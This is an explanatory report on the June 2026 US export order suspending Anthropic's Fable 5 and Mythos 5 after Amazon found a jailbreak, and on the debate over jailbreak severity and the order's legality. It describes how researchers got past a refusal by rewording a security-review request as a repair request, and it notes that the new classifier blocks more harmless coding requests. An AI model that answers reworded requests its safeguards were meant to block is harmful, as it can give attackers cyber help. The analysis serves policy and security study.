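On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had the strict cyber classifiers described above. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing software flaws before criminals exploit them. Three days later, after officials heard that researchers had jailbroken Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either version. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

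In this section, *controlled information* means help with cyberattacks that Anthropic withholds. The order relied on export law but restricted the models as a whole and did not classify any particular answer.

### From release to withdrawal

The report came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reconstruct the events in *The week that changed AI* from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the company told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House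 ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

The two sides give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

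In all three versions, the models were still online when the order came, at 5:21 p.m. according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

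The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, gave only a general reason. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports. Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specifics and that the government had described the jailbreak only verbally.

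A ban based on nationality is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because an American criminal can use one as easily as a foreign spy can. The order also covered Mythos 5, which the public could not use. The order fits better with an older dispute over foreign access. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that were to receive Mythos, and officials approved it. The company later added about 50 more. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China, and the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Amazon's report may therefore have triggered an order that some officials already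 wanted.

### How access returned

Commerce eased the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he added that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but the letter did not explain the phrase. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as relying on a Commerce evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented. Fable 5 was back online on 1 July.

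Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments continue earlier work, and Anthropic does not describe them as conditions that Commerce imposed.

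### Whether it was a jailbreak

According to CNAS, the administration described the problem as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic called it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, thought it wasn't a jailbreak.

Amazon has not published its report, but Anthropic showed it to Moussouris, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. According to her account in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review. When the researchers reworded this as a repair request, Fable 5 helped, and they turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris considers this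 the normal work of defenders, who must find a flaw, fix it and check the fix. In *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026), she calls this "Defense Oriented Prompting".

Anthropic chose Moussouris, and she opposed the order. But she also advises the Commerce Department on information systems and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty, so she isn't obviously biased toward the company. Other security specialists signed an open letter asking Commerce to lift the controls, though she acknowledges that they had not read Amazon's report. Their letter is evidence of how the order hurt defenders, but it does not corroborate her account of what the model did.

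By the definition used so far, a jailbreak is designed to get answers that safeguards *should* block. Amazon's researchers meant to get past a refusal, which fits the first part of that definition, but it is harder to say whether Fable 5 should have refused. Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls these requests a safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It places Amazon's technique inside the margin. Anthropic thus agrees with Moussouris that the work was routine and defensive, but still counts the technique as a minor jailbreak because the filter was supposed to stop it.

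The measured rates depend on whether a tester labels the repair request a plain question or a jailbreak. A programmer who had started with that request would never have seen a refusal, and a tester would have recorded a plain query that Fable 5 answered, raising the plain rate, *a*. Amazon's researchers sent a similar request after a refusal, so a tester could record the same answer as a successful attack, raising the rate under attack, *a′*. Many software security requests could be counted either way because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws.

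### Whether other models gave the same answers

An attacker gains nothing from a jailbreak if another model gives the same answer to a plain question. Suppose, in a hypothetical test, that Fable 5 finds none of 20 flaws when asked directly and all 20 after a jailbreak. Measured on Fable 5 alone, the jailbreak adds 20 flaws. If an older model finds 15 of them when asked directly, the jailbreak adds only five, and if the older model finds all 20, it adds none. The comparison therefore needs to include plain questions to every model the attacker can use, as well as to the one under attack.

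Anthropic says it ran such a comparison and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the flaws Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models Anthropic tested on that task could produce the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five Claude models in Anthropic's study of jailbroken accuracy.

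This is strong evidence if the tests were sound, but the published description leaves several gaps.

- Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result. No independent team appears to have published a replication, and outsiders can't attempt an exact one without Amazon's report.
- The statement of 12 June says that other public models could find the flaws "without requiring a bypass". The fuller account of 30 June says only that the models "could" find them and "could" write the demonstration. It doesn't say whether they did so in answer to plain requests, how many attempts they needed, or whether the testers pointed them to the right part of the code.
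- Amazon used flaws that were already catalogued or that its own researchers had planted. On easy flaws, strong and weak models may do equally well. The government's worry was about what Fable 5 could do on hard ones.

The last and most serious gap is that it's unclear whether a rewording that gets Fable 5 to work on easy code would also get it to work on difficult code, where older models would fail. It might, because Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, and Anthropic says that model is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. That may be true of the results in Amazon's report, but the technique could have exposed more on harder code. A tester could check by trying the reworded request on Fable 5 with code whose flaws Mythos 5 can find and older models can't.

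Other evidence favours Anthropic. The government had the same report but never published an example of something only Fable 5 could do. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell below the level set by Mythos. If GPT-5.5 can produce the output in the report, that output falls below the official's threshold. Researchers from CAISI, the government's testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", though Anthropic's post is the only source for this.

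Requests blocked by Fable 5's new classifier still go to Opus 4.8, which, according to Anthropic, could find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, a user with the code from Amazon's report would still get much the same information. The classifier adds protection only where Fable 5 would have done better than Opus 4.8.

### Four axes of severity

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the Washington think tank CNAS argued that officials need a standard way to judge jailbreaks. Its four criteria are universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the resulting material is) and diffusion (how widely the method can spread). The table applies them to Amazon's technique.

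| Axis | Range, from mild to severe | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | One prompt; many in one field; many across fields | It gave access to one kind of behaviour, according to Anthropic | Whether anyone tried it on other kinds of cyber request |
| Depth | One reply; a conversation; a long agent task | Researchers did several steps by hand, according to Luta Security | Whether it works when Fable 5 acts as an agent |
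| Unlocks | Minor or available elsewhere; severe and otherwise out of reach | Known or planted flaws and one exploit demonstration, which other models matched in Anthropic's tests | What the government believed it unlocked, and how it does on hard flaws |
| Diffusion | One expert team; groups sharing methods; open publication | It took little skill, and descriptions were public within days | Whether anyone misused it before 12 June |

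The technique's universality rating depends on whether one counts the types of task it covers or the programs an attacker could use it to examine. Anthropic counts types of task, of which the technique seems to cover one, and therefore calls it narrow. It might be called broad if one counted programs, because a programmer can ask for that task on almost any software. The July tests in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which Fable 5 withstood, do not settle the question, because Anthropic had added the new classifier by then.

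The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak, which Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, had already gone deeper than anything described in the published accounts of Amazon's work. Amazon's apparently shallower finding led to the order, so officials either knew something that has not been made public or were not ranking jailbreaks by depth.

Diffusion is the only axis on which the public record supports a high rating. CNAS does not say how to combine the four ratings, and the choice matters here. Averaging them would make a method look moderately serious if it spread easily, even if it were almost worthless because it only produced something freely available.

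The AI companies have since proposed a rule that avoids this. In its post of 30 June, Anthropic suggested scoring jailbreaks on capability gain, breadth, ease of turning them into an attack, and ease of discovery. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft framework with four similar scores, each from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the score for capability gain over existing tools sets a minimum and maximum for the other scores. If Anthropic's comparison holds, Amazon's technique would score zero for capability gain, however easy it was to use. The Forum adds that a zero does not mean a jailbreak is harmless. It is taking comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it until then.

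This rule is a good measure of what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, but it has a flaw as a rule for developers. If two companies' models can both give the same dangerous answer after a jailbreak, each company can say that the jailbreak of its own model adds nothing, because the attacker could use the other. Both jailbreaks then score low, and the answer remains available. The baseline also rises as ordinary models improve, so a leak that scores three one year could score zero two years later without becoming any less harmful. A fairer test would measure what an attacker could get if every developer fixed the weakness, although open-weight models already in circulation would limit what those fixes could achieve.

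### Legal objections to the order

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, and those letters name particular customers. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

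The order's scope also fits poorly with the rule that the letter cites. Harvard Law Review identifies that rule as a provision on military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order also applied to Canadians and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Commerce also cited a broader power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, but those controls must still concern an export.

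The main objection is that using a model over the internet does not release its technology to the user, as explained earlier. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories copy models by *distillation*, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training their own on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and others of doing this. According to Harvard Law Review, the department's 2016 rule on potential access counts against this argument too. Treating individual answers as exports would not justify the order either, because the letter named two models but no controlled item that their answers might help produce.

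Anthropic might also have claimed the exemption for published software, since it had offered Fable 5 to the general public. But the main objection was that letting people use a model does not release it to them, and if so, it is hard to see how the same access could publish it.

Other legal routes looked no better. Commerce could have put model parameters on its control list, but the entry that would have covered them belonged to the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that the Trump administration had already disowned. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but it bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". He also raised the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

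No court seems to have ruled on any of this. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a US company, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to.

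### The case for acting quickly

The strongest practical argument for the order is that officials had to decide before anyone knew what the jailbreak could do. The underlying model was exceptionally good at hacking, and the warning came from a company with a large financial interest in Anthropic's success. If the technique had worked on difficult code, each day the model stayed online would have given attackers more time to use it. A suspension was reversible, and the government lifted it within three weeks. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access.

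Just Security also suggests that without broader AI safety rules, Commerce may have no option except private, one-off orders. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process, set by law and based on technical facts.

These arguments support a short pause to check the facts better than they support an 18-day order. Moussouris read the report and thought it described routine work, so government specialists could presumably have tested that view within days. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection. Defenders also lost access to the model. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less willing to discuss weaknesses with officials, which would make later jailbreaks harder to assess.

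### Rules and guidance since June

Commerce still appears to have issued no public guidance on when a model's answer counts as an export, or on when a jailbreak justifies export controls.

The White House has a separate process for testing models before release. Under an executive order of 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, it asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised a framework for these tests by early August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House does not plan to release the details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the tests include checking if other models give the same answers. HSF Kramer doubts how voluntary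 the review is, since Anthropic had cooperated with it and still received the June export order.

In November 2026 Commerce extended export controls to another kind of remote access. Its new rule requires licences when exporters know that advanced chips will go to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers computing used to train or supply models for these companies. Commerce had previously treated such services as outside its regulations and had backed the remote-access bill mentioned earlier, which Congress has not enacted. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether Commerce has the power to impose every part of the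 rule.

The rule takes the department further towards treating a service as something it can license, as it did with Fable 5. But the licence requirements the two law firms describe depend on the chips, the amount of computing power and who the customers are, not on what a model tells its users or whether they needed a jailbreak to get it.
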